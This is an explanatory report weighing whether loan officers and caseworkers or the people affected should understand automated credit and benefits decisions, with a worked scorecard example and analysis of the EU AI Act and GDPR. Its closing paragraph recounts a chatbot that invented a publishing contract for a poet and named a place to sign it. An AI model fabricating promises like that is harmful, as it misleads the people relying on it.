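# Who should understand an AI decision, the operator or the person affected by it

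## How an automated decision is made and what there is to understand

Organisations use automated systems to decide, or to help decide, how they treat individual people. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, benefits agencies to pick out claims for investigation, and employers to sort job applications. The systems make mistakes, as people do in the same work, and somebody can lose a home or an income because of a mistake. Nobody will correct it unless someone recognises that the decision is wrong and someone, not necessarily the same person, has the power to change it.

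Lawmakers and researchers disagree about who should recognise a wrong decision. Some designs rely on the employee who works with the system. Others rely on the person affected, who then needs an explanation and a way to challenge the outcome. Sceptics think neither will catch enough errors and that outside bodies such as auditors, regulators and courts should do it instead. The choice matters because these parties have different information. A loan officer sees a score and a file but knows nothing else about the applicant's life, while the applicant knows her own life but has usually never seen the file. Even an accurate explanation can therefore go to someone who cannot tell that the decision is wrong.

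This report refers throughout to two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data and restricts decisions that a machine takes without meaningful human involvement. The EU AI Act sets duties for organisations that build and use AI systems, with special obligations for "high-risk" uses such as credit assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which the EU has postponed these obligations. The start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

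### Who is involved and what each of them sees

Two of the terms in this report come from Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that uses a scoring system is its deployer, and also its provider if it built the system itself. The operator here is the deployer's employee who sees the system's output and can act on it, such as a loan officer or a benefits caseworker. The Act uses "operator" differently, for the companies along the supply chain. The affected person is the one the decision is about.

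The provider trained the model and tested it on past cases, so it knows how the model behaves in general, but it may never come across this applicant. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the deployer some of this, including how accurate the system is and what could affect that accuracy. The deployer holds the applicant's file, the score and its own lending rules. The operator sees whatever part of this the deployer puts on the screen. The affected person sees the least, since she has only what she typed into the form and the letter she later receives.

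### From application to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman fills in a form to apply for a bank loan. The bank adds information from its own databases and from outside sources, such as court judgments. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes these as the usual sources. The system then uses the information to calculate a risk score, a number that expresses how likely an outcome is. In lending, that outcome is usually default.

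This bank uses a points scorecard, on which more points mean less risk. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* explains that a scorecard sorts each fact into a band worth a fixed number of points. Anyone who has the card can add up the total by hand. "Credit use" below means how much of her available credit she is already using.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
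| Payment history | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Credit use | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| Length of record | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | 240 | 115 |

The bank accepts at 160 points or more. She has 125, so the system recommends a refusal.

Points on a scorecard stand for odds, and the designer fixes how many points double them. Suppose that on this card the 35 points she is missing would double the odds of repayment, and that among people who score exactly 160, ten repay for every one who defaults. Then among people who score 125, five repay for every one who defaults. Out of six applicants like her, five would repay, but the bank turns away all six because it will not accept a one-in-six chance of default. Freiesleben and colleagues treat where to set such a threshold as an ethical decision for the lender. So refusing someone who would have repaid does not by itself show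 that anything malfunctioned.

The recommendation now goes to a loan officer for human oversight, in which a person monitors the system's output and can correct, override or stop it. A familiar weakness of this stage is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as over-reliance on AI outputs and examines the legal consequences of the Act's explicit mention of it. An officer who sees 125 against a cut-off of 160, and has forty more files waiting, may simply agree.

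The lender then sends a letter, which can include the principal reasons, a short list of the factors that counted most against the applicant. US law requires lenders to state these reasons. The simplest way to find them is to rank the gaps in the table: payment history (50), credit use (45), length of record (15) and recent applications (5). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, says in its *Comment for 1002.9* that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted, so the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

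Ranking against the maximum is a simplification. The two methods the CFPB describes compare the applicant with the average points of other applicants, such as those who passed narrowly, which can change the list of reasons. Suppose narrow passers average 60 points for payment history, 50 for credit use, 30 for length of record and 20 for recent applications. Our applicant is 25 points below average on credit use and 20 below on payment history, but above average on the other two. Credit use becomes the first reason and the two above-average factors drop off the list, although her record and score are the same.

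The letter might instead contain a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future ones. For example, she would have reached 160 with 35 more points for credit use. (A usable letter would convert the points into money owed.) She would also have reached 160 with 35 more points for payment history, or with many combinations of the two. All these counterfactuals are true, and the bank chooses which one she gets.

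If she believes the decision was right, she can pay down her cards and apply again, which researchers call recourse. If she doubts the decision, she needs it to be contestable, meaning that she can challenge it and have it changed if it is wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability more narrowly. The information she has must give her a basis for demanding that the bank revoke the decision. They require evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but may not be enough to win it.

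### Three ways for the decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues write the decision as a comparison. With the repayment case in mind, the system accepts if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the set of facts on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that a person with those facts will repay, and τ is the threshold. The notation is useful because it separates the file, the model and the lender's own rule, and each of them can be at fault while the other two are fine.

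In a **data error**, the system worked from wrong facts about the person. Suppose another customer's late payments were recorded on our applicant's file, perhaps because the two share a name. Her true payment history is worth 80 points, which brings her total to 165, so the bank should have accepted her.

She knows that she paid on time but not what the file contains. The loan officer can read the file but can't tell that it is wrong, because somebody else's late payments look exactly like her own would. The letter helps her find the error only by luck. If "payment history" heads the list of reasons, she may become suspicious, but if she gets the counterfactual about credit use, she will probably just pay down her cards. Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the bank has got wrong. She will discover the error only if the counterfactual she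 receives happens to mention that ratio. Their remedy, which is much simpler than explaining the model, is for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

A **logic error** occurs when the facts are right but the model weighs them badly or leaves out relevant ones. Suppose the late payments really are hers, but she has also paid her rent on time for ten years. The scorecard doesn't include rent, so this history doesn't affect her score.

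Here the facts are more scattered. She knows about the rent but not that the card leaves it out, and she will not learn this from a list of principal reasons, since under the CFPB's guidance the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. The provider knows what is on the card. Only someone with the lending records for thousands of loans can determine whether reliable tenants with 125 points repay more often than other people with 125 points. In this case the operator may be well placed, since an officer who hears about the rent and knows that the card omits it can recognize that her score does not reflect it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to submit such evidence, but concede that the lender typically has no estimate of how much it changes the odds, so the two sides often end up negotiating.

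Some errors in a model's logic are hidden from both the operator and the person affected. Developers can usually train many models that fit the same data about equally well but may disagree about a particular person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the provider trains ten equally good models on the same data, and four would accept our applicant while six would refuse her. Whichever answer the evidence in her file supports, at least four of the ten models are wrong, and the bank ended up with one of the six partly by chance. That seems to me a serious reason for a second look, yet neither she nor the loan officer could discover it unless someone trained the other nine.

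In a **policy error**, the system applies its rule correctly, but the rule is unlawful or unjust. The applicant with the corrected file has 165 points, having lost ten for payment history because she did miss one small bill years ago. The bank also has a separate rule that refuses anyone who ever missed a payment, however small, so it refuses her even though her data is accurate and her score is a passing one.

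This time there may be no hidden fact about her. The officer knows the rule, and she may know it too, since the CFPB requires a lender to disclose any single factor that triggers an automatic refusal. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the rule is acceptable. Judging that mostly requires other applicants' records, to find out how many people the rule shuts out, who they are, and whether they would have repaid. The lender has those records, though they can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator or a court may be able to demand the records, but an applicant with only her own refusal letter cannot, and the officer's job is to apply the rule. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside because they judge a lender by its own principles, so a lender that faithfully follows a bad principle passes their test.

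### Explaining a model, explaining a decision, and changing it

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* calls explanations of a whole model global and explanations of a single decision local. For example, it is a global fact that the card has no line for rent, and a local fact that our applicant got 40 points for payment history. With a scorecard it is easy to get from global facts to local ones, because each decision is made by adding up points from the card. Nobody can do this by eye with a model that combines two hundred decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the applicant's data. A second program has to produce an explanation afterwards, and that explanation may be wrong even when the model is right.

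Huang and Grote associate the two levels with different tasks. It is for experts to judge, from a model's track record, whether a bank is justified in using it at all. An applicant can ask, perhaps with help, whether the bank should revoke its refusal in her case. A good answer at one level does not settle the question at the other. A model that is right about 95 people in 100 is still wrong about five, and the applicant may be one of them.

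Understanding a decision is also different from being able to change it. In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, *Article 14* treats the operator's ability to interpret the output correctly separately from the ability to disregard, override or reverse it. *Article 26* requires deployers to give their human overseers authority as well as competence and training. The affected person is in a weaker position. In many high-risk cases, *Article 86* entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a different decision. Even if she is certain that the late payments on her file belong to someone else, the 125 will stay on the screen until somebody at the bank changes it.

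## The case for giving the understanding to the operator

The first reason to inform operators is that they can correct mistakes. At the bank, the loan officer is the person who can change the score of 125, and an officer who knows the score is wrong can correct it the same afternoon.

The officer can also do so before anyone suffers. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it describes real-time review as potentially the most consequential kind of human oversight, because the operator can still step in before the system's output takes effect. Suppose our applicant wants the loan for a flat, and the seller will wait two weeks. If the officer notices that the late payments belong to another customer, the applicant gets the loan and may never learn that anything went wrong.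 If the applicant has to find the error herself, she must wait for the refusal, get hold of her file, write to the bank and wait again. By the time the bank corrects the error, the seller could have sold the flat to someone else. A benefits claimant in the same position might go a month without rent money.

This argument doesn't hold for every system. The EDPS points out that a system that picks out people for the police to arrest and search can harm them before a human assessment leads to their release. But a bank or a benefits agency can usually hold back a decision letter until someone has looked at the case.

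Operators can also protect people who would never appeal. Some of them, as the EDPS notes, don't know that an automated system is judging them. Others may know but assume that the bank is right, or be too ill to argue. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, one in ten of them appeals, and every appeal succeeds. The bank then corrects 100 decisions. Officers who recognised only one wrong refusal in five would correct 200. More generally, operators correct more errors than appeals do whenever

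c > a × s

where c is the share of wrong decisions that operators catch and correct, a is the share of wronged people who appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. The inequality leaves out the correct decisions that operators spoil by overriding them, and c may be low in practice, as experiments on operators suggest. But it shows that operators don't have to be very good to be worth having if few people appeal.

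An officer also sees hundreds of files, while the applicant sees one letter. After a few weeks the officer might notice that the late payments on several files all came from one supplier of court records, and that the addresses don't match. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, examine many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system. An officer who can't repair the matching program can alert the people who can, and they can fix it for every customer, whereas a successful appeal may fix only one file.

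It also seems fair that the bank should pay someone to check the system, since the bank chose it and profits from it. The bank can train its officers once and use that training on every later file, whereas an applicant would have to learn how credit scoring works just to understand a single letter.

Finally, an organisation can tell its staff things it would not want to tell the public. Suppose a benefits agency flags claims where the bank account changed just before a payment. If it explained this to every claimant, a fraudster would learn to wait a few weeks. A lender may also not want competitors to see its scorecard. The caseworker and the loan officer can know these details and keep them confidential. This is a better reason for hiding how a model works than for hiding what is on someone's file, since a fraudster would gain very little if our applicant saw her late payments on file.

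### How the AI Act builds this design

Under the EU AI Act, information about a high-risk system goes from the provider to the deployer and then to the operator. Article 13 covers the first step and, in the European Commission's edition, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups, the input data it needs, any features for explaining its output, and how the deployer can keep and read its logs.

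For our scorecard, the instructions might warn that scores are less reliable for people with short credit records. They might also require payment records to match on date of birth as well as name. The bank receives these instructions, but Article 13 does not entitle the applicant to a copy.

Sometimes the operator does not receive enough information either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for developers. Their example is a recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose language model. That company owes the tool's developer much less documentation than it owes the authorities, and trade secrecy can reduce it further. The recruiter using the tool may then struggle to oversee it. This is a problem for the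 argument from confidentiality, which assumes that the operator gets to know the details.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's edition, lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

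| Item | Ability | What it could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the card leaves out rent, and notices if refusals suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that it is tempting to agree with a score when forty files are waiting |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reads 125 as five repayments for every default, and not as a prediction that this applicant will default |
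| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approves the loan despite the 125 |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halts scoring when the court records turn out to be faulty |

These are demanding abilities. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models how law can keep human oversight effective, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. It adds that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. An inspector can easily check that the screen has an override button, but it is much harder to check whether the officer would recognise a case that calls for it. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a loan needs only one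 officer.

Article 26 then requires the deployer, here the bank, to give its overseers the necessary support as well as competence, training and authority. The bank must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Yet Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Financial institutions also meet its general duty to monitor the system if they follow the governance rules of financial services law.

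A bank has these duties even if a loan officer makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's guidelines confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2027 but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. It kept the requirement that overseers be competent, but weakened the separate duty to make staff literate in AI. Organisations must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

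### What the operator would see on the screen

The Act's requirements and the proposals built on them suggest what a good screen would contain, though the Act doesn't prescribe one. Punzi and colleagues ask developers which tools help an overseer interpret the output, and mention counterfactuals, examples, counterexamples and the importance of each factor. The EDPS adds confidence scores and a clear rationale for the decision.

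For our applicant, the screen could show her score of 125, the cut-off of 160 and the points for each factor. Beside the late payments, it could show where the record came from and how the bank matched it to her, for instance "name matches, date of birth missing". A weak match would give the officer a reason to doubt payments that otherwise look like hers. The screen could also note that the card ignores rent, which might prompt the officer to ask the applicant about it. The officer would then need ways to correct the file, approve the loan or refer the case to a colleague.

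A benefits caseworker would need different information. The EDPS gives the example of an eligibility system that finds income records that conflict with the claimant's declaration, or signs of hardship that no document proves. It recommends that the system alert a person in such cases and hand over control where necessary. The caseworker's screen could show the two income figures side by side, with the period each one covers, because a yearly figure and a fortnightly figure can conflict even if nobody lied.

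The EDPS warns that too much information can overload operators, and notes that even the colours on a screen can push them towards accepting an output too quickly. For work that isn't urgent, it suggests that the operator record a judgement before seeing the system's. The loan officer would read the file, write "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the 125. If the two disagree, the bank can investigate why. If officers keep changing their answers to match the score, the bank has evidence of automation bias.

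### What the operator needs

Defenders of this design think an operator needs more than a good screen. Several of them build on a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, which set out four conditions for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates them. Overseers need the ability to change what happens (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access). They also need self-control, which an exhausted person may lack, and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

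Gaube and colleagues break the work down further. The officer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. In the case of the misattributed late payments, the weak match must be on the screen, and the officer must look at it and understand that the payments may belong to someone else. The officer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the bank's procedures must make it practical to correct the file. If any of these conditions is not met, the bank sends the refusal.

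Competence comes partly from training, and the EDPS wants operators to practise on cases that the system got wrong. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may also lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, an officer who has never assessed an application without a score may struggle to say what is wrong with a score.

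It is easy to underestimate how much time an operator needs to check an AI system's decisions. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Lending differs from grading, but a loan officer also needs enough time for each file. At ten minutes each, forty files take six hours and forty minutes, so a bank that expects careful review of them all has to give the officer most of a working day.

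Formal authority to override an algorithm can be of little use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes the principle that overriding must not harm an employee's career where the employer measures throughput. The loan officer's mistakes are also not equally visible. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the bad loan to the officer, but it will probably never find out if the officer wrongly confirms a refusal.

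An employer can test whether these conditions hold. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tell the screener whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS suggests that this technique could help keep other overseers alert. A bank could plant files with known errors among the real ones, which would also give it an estimate of c, the share of wrong decisions its officers catch. This estimate would be more informative than how often officers agree with the system, since high agreement could mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking.

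### The operator works for the organisation

Even if the bank meets all these conditions, the officer still works for the bank whose decision is in question. This is a problem even if everyone is honest. When the bank wrongly refuses our applicant, it loses the profit on one loan among thousands, while she loses the flat, so the bank has reason to check less than she would want. A benefits agency may have even less reason to check, because wrongly stopping a payment saves it money, at least until someone complains.

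The EDPS reports that many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed automated welfare debts without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. It also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

Defenders of the design can reply that we already trust employees to act against their employer's immediate interests. Doctors, for example, have duties to their patients that the hospital employing them can't cancel. A bank could likewise write a duty to the applicant into the loan officer's role, and the EDPS recommends clear roles and ethical training for this purpose. But a professional body outside the hospital helps protect a doctor who refuses an order, and many loan officers and caseworkers have nothing comparable.

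Employers can also make decisions depend less on one person's loyalty. Under the "four-eyes principle", a second employee checks the first one's decision, or both judge the case without seeing each other's answer. The EDPS also discusses the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposals for "institutionalised distrust", which include rotating supervisors and involving several people in oversight. These measures help against carelessness and individual bias, but they help less when both employees have absorbed the same targets. The EDPS cites a study suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where the organisation's norms are biased.

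Liability would give the employer its own reason to care whether the operator understands the decision, but it matters who bears it. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires a person to have caused the outcome and understood the situation well enough. In its experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Punishing a loan officer who had 15 seconds and no real power to override would therefore be unfair. It would also let the bank avoid responsibility, and the EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats.

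Holding the organisation liable makes more sense, since it sets the caseloads and targets. The EU had planned to make this easier with an AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. The paper expects that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real, but our applicant is not a party to the contract between her bank and its software supplier.

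The reply is stronger for data and logic errors than for policy errors. A bank loses money when it confuses two customers or ignores evidence that someone would repay, so an officer who catches a data or logic error also helps the bank. But if the bank's policy is to refuse everyone who has ever missed a payment, an officer who keeps approving such people is disobeying the bank, and neither training nor a better screen will change that.

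## The case for giving the understanding to the person affected

Supporters of explaining a decision to the person affected, such as a rejected loan applicant, make four separate arguments. First, she knows facts about her life that no file contains. Second, she has the strongest motive to look for an error, since it may have cost her the loan and, unlike the bank's staff, she has no targets to meet or manager to please. Third, she needs reasons in order to plan and act. Fourth, people who hold power over her ought to answer to her for how they use it. The first two arguments work only if explanations lead to corrections, but the last two could hold even without them.

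### Her knowledge and her motive

An organisation's records can be accurate and still mislead. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the example of an Australian welfare system that estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. A fruit picker who earned all her income in summer and claimed benefits in winter would seem to have been earning while she claimed, so the system would send her a debt notice. A caseworker who checked her yearly income would find it correct, but the fruit picker knows which months she worked. Vredenburgh reports that once public campaigns had released the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

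The fruit picker already knew the facts, so she needed to know the rule. The loan applicant has to see her file to discover that it lists another customer's late payments. She couldn't learn from either the rule or the file that four out of ten equally good models would have accepted her.

Finding an error in an AI decision takes effort, and the person affected has more reason to make that effort. An applicant who is about to lose a flat might spend an evening checking a loan decision, but a loan officer with forty files won't spend that long on one of them.

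However, people may want to find an error even when there is none, since someone who really did pay late also wants the loan. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of the wrongly refused and half of the rightly refused complain. The bank must then review 500 complaints to correct 50 errors, or ten for each error. Giving people good reasons might improve this ratio, since some will recognise the late payments as their own and drop the matter. But if people can't use the explanations they get, these two arguments are much weaker.

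### What a bank that made no mistakes would still owe her

If a bank never wrongly refused anyone, a refused applicant would have no errors to find, but she would still have to decide what to do next. She could pay down her cards, wait until her record is longer, or give up on the flat and renew her lease. Without the bank's reasons, she can only guess which of these makes sense. Her ability to reach judgements and make plans for reasons of her own, which philosophers call deliberative agency, is at stake. Deliberative agency can't give her a right to everything that would help her plan. Plausibly, she has a right only to information that matters a great deal to her life and that some identifiable person or organisation can provide.

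Vredenburgh bases a fuller argument on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers the abilities to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, adjust one's behaviour to those rules, and get mistakes or unfairness remedied. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid. Someone who dislikes a tennis club's rules can leave, but doing without credit, work or benefits is much harder. Vredenburgh applies the argument to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and opens with the example of Kafka's *The Trial*.

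She thinks the institution should state its rules and its reasons for them and, to help people plan, say what generally leads to the outcome they want. She doesn't ask for a trace of the calculation. Our bank might say that it refuses people below 160 points because too many of them default, and that people who use less of their available credit default less often. It could still use a more complicated model to make the actual decisions.

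Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh's version partly avoids this objection, since the bank's staff can state and defend a rule without extracting anything from the model. But sometimes nobody has a reason to give. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, mention a finding that dog ownership correlates negatively with creditworthiness. A bank could truthfully tell a dog owner that her dog lowered her score, but could add only that the data showed this pattern. Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that distribute serious harms or entitlements without giving people a chance to understand how to comply.

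The argument from planning holds even if the bank corrects nothing, as long as its explanation is true. If the bank wrongly blames her credit use, she may spend a year paying down her cards for nothing. Vredenburgh also points out that long-term planning is rational only if people can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes fixed.

The argument from power depends even less on errors. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Vredenburgh recounts that the teachers could find nobody to explain the firings. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. Her question would have been fair even if every teacher the city fired had been bad at the job.

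The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about governing power. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, knowledge of this power must be widely available, and people must be able to challenge it. This seems right, but it supports explaining a system to the public as much as to one applicant. A bank could publish its rules and still ignore her letter, so to be answerable to her it also needs someone who will reply.

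These arguments hold even if explanations don't help correct errors, but an organisation can satisfy them too easily. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles distinguish the value of an explanation in itself from its value as a means to something else. They worry that an appeal to autonomy alone will be outweighed by concrete interests such as trade secrecy, because nobody can say how much explanation autonomy requires. They also describe a possible "autonomy placebo", information that merely stops people from feeling powerless. What an applicant needs to know to challenge a refusal is a much clearer standard, so defenders of the right to explanation have a practical reason to keep the arguments about errors even if they care more about dignity.

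### From notice to remedy

For an explanation to change a decision, several other things have to happen. The table lists them in order and shows which parts the GDPR supplies. We assume the bank refused our applicant automatically, without a loan officer. Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human participation, if they have legal or similarly significant effects.

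| Step | What happens | What the GDPR supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns that a system scored her | Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell her about automated decision-making |
| Reasons | She learns why the bank refused her | Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved"; Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision |
| Access to the data | She sees the late payments on her file | Article 15 lets her request her personal data |
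| Chance to respond | She says the payments belong to someone else | Article 22(3) lets her express her point of view |
| Review | A person who can change the result looks again | Article 22(3) lets her obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| Remedy | The bank corrects the file and decides again | She can have wrong data corrected, but Article 22(3) doesn't specify what must follow a successful challenge |

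The quality of the review depends heavily on who does it. Selbst and Powles quote draft guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities said human intervention must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five points at which a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may lack reasons for the decision, evidence to test those reasons, a forum to hear the challenge, a standard by which the forum decides, or a remedy after winning. The GDPR's list of safeguards barely addresses the standard. If a bank never tells someone what would count as proof that the late payments on her record aren't hers, the reviewer can reject whatever she sends.

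Each step depends on the one before, so small losses compound. If 90% of the wronged applicants who reach each of the six steps get through it, about 53% (0.9⁶) obtain a remedy. At 70% per step, only about 12% do. A law that perfects the explanation but neglects the other five steps will therefore correct few errors.

Stewart thinks evidence is the neglected step in challenging an algorithmic decision. He or she collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or agencies challenged such decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in one of 11. Success included settlements of $50,000 or more. Stewart says the difference almost certainly reflects selection effects. The coding may exaggerate it further, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the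 challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a strong case can do more easily. So the figures do not show that giving everyone access would produce a similar success rate.

A bank can give the applicant evidence without giving her the scorecard. Stewart proposes letting people submit modified inputs to see whether the result changes, and Huang and Grote propose something similar with a limited number of tries. If our applicant resubmitted her application without the late payments, the system would return 165 points and an acceptance, so she would know that those payments decided the case and were worth disputing. She would still have to show that they weren't hers. The limit on tries makes sense for the bank, since a competitor with unlimited tries could reconstruct much of the scorecard.

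### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Lawyers were arguing about the applicant's right to reasons before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi respond to widespread claims that the law would create a right to explanation. They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, which is possible only after the decision is made. In their view, the GDPR requires only the general kind, and they call this a "right to be informed".

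Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation. Only Recital 71 does, and a recital can help courts interpret a law but can't create a legal duty by itself. The omission looks deliberate to Wachter and colleagues because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text, the Council preferred a recital, and the final law followed the Council.

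That leaves Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 cover notices the bank gives around the time it collects her data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 lets her ask later, but it uses the same wording, including the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests a description of the system in advance. Wachter and colleagues add that EU countries had mostly read a similar right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive as covering only general information.

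Selbst and Powles argue from the word "meaningful" that the information must be meaningful to the applicant, who probably has no technical training, and must at least let her exercise her rights. For example, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They consider the drafting history inconclusive, partly because the negotiators may have left an explanation out of Article 22 thinking that other articles already provided for it.

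They also reject the sharp distinction between general and specific explanations. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete description of the model and her own data are enough to work out her result. For example, with our scorecard and the cut-off, she could predict the refusal before the bank made it.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper suggests. Both accept that the GDPR gives the person affected a binding right to some information about the system's logic, and that Article 22(3) does not itself contain a right to explanation. Neither side thinks the bank must give a complete account of its model. Wachter and colleagues do not oppose explaining decisions, since they recommend new legislation to improve transparency and two of them helped to propose counterfactual explanations.

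Suppose a bank refuses a woman credit and tells her only that it considers payment history, credit use, length of record and recent applications. She can't work out from this why it refused her, and whether the bank has complied is disputed. The information could satisfy the right to be informed, but Selbst and Powles would say that it isn't meaningful, because she can't use it to contest the refusal.

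Selbst and Powles have the better argument about the word "meaningful", since a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. Their argument from determinism is weaker. It shows that a complete explanation would settle an applicant's case, but the law doesn't require one. And if the model were made of two hundred decision trees, she could run her own data, get the same refusal and still not know why. The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a right to an explanation, and Article 86 of the AI Act adds an explicit right for many high-risk systems.

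### Whether oversight research centres on the wrong person

The law at least gives the affected person a role. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually does not. Researchers study whether a judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgement when using an AI system. Ji thinks they should also study whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

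Ji writes mainly about life choices, a broader subject than loans or benefits. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big choices that transform a person's life, can't be reversed, and close off other lives the person might have led. Ji argues that AI systems can create an illusion of opting, in which people seem to choose a career or another path while losing the ability to form and revise their own goals. In one example, a chatbot promised a publishing contract to a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems, and named a place to sign it. He prepared for the meeting, but the chatbot had invented everything.

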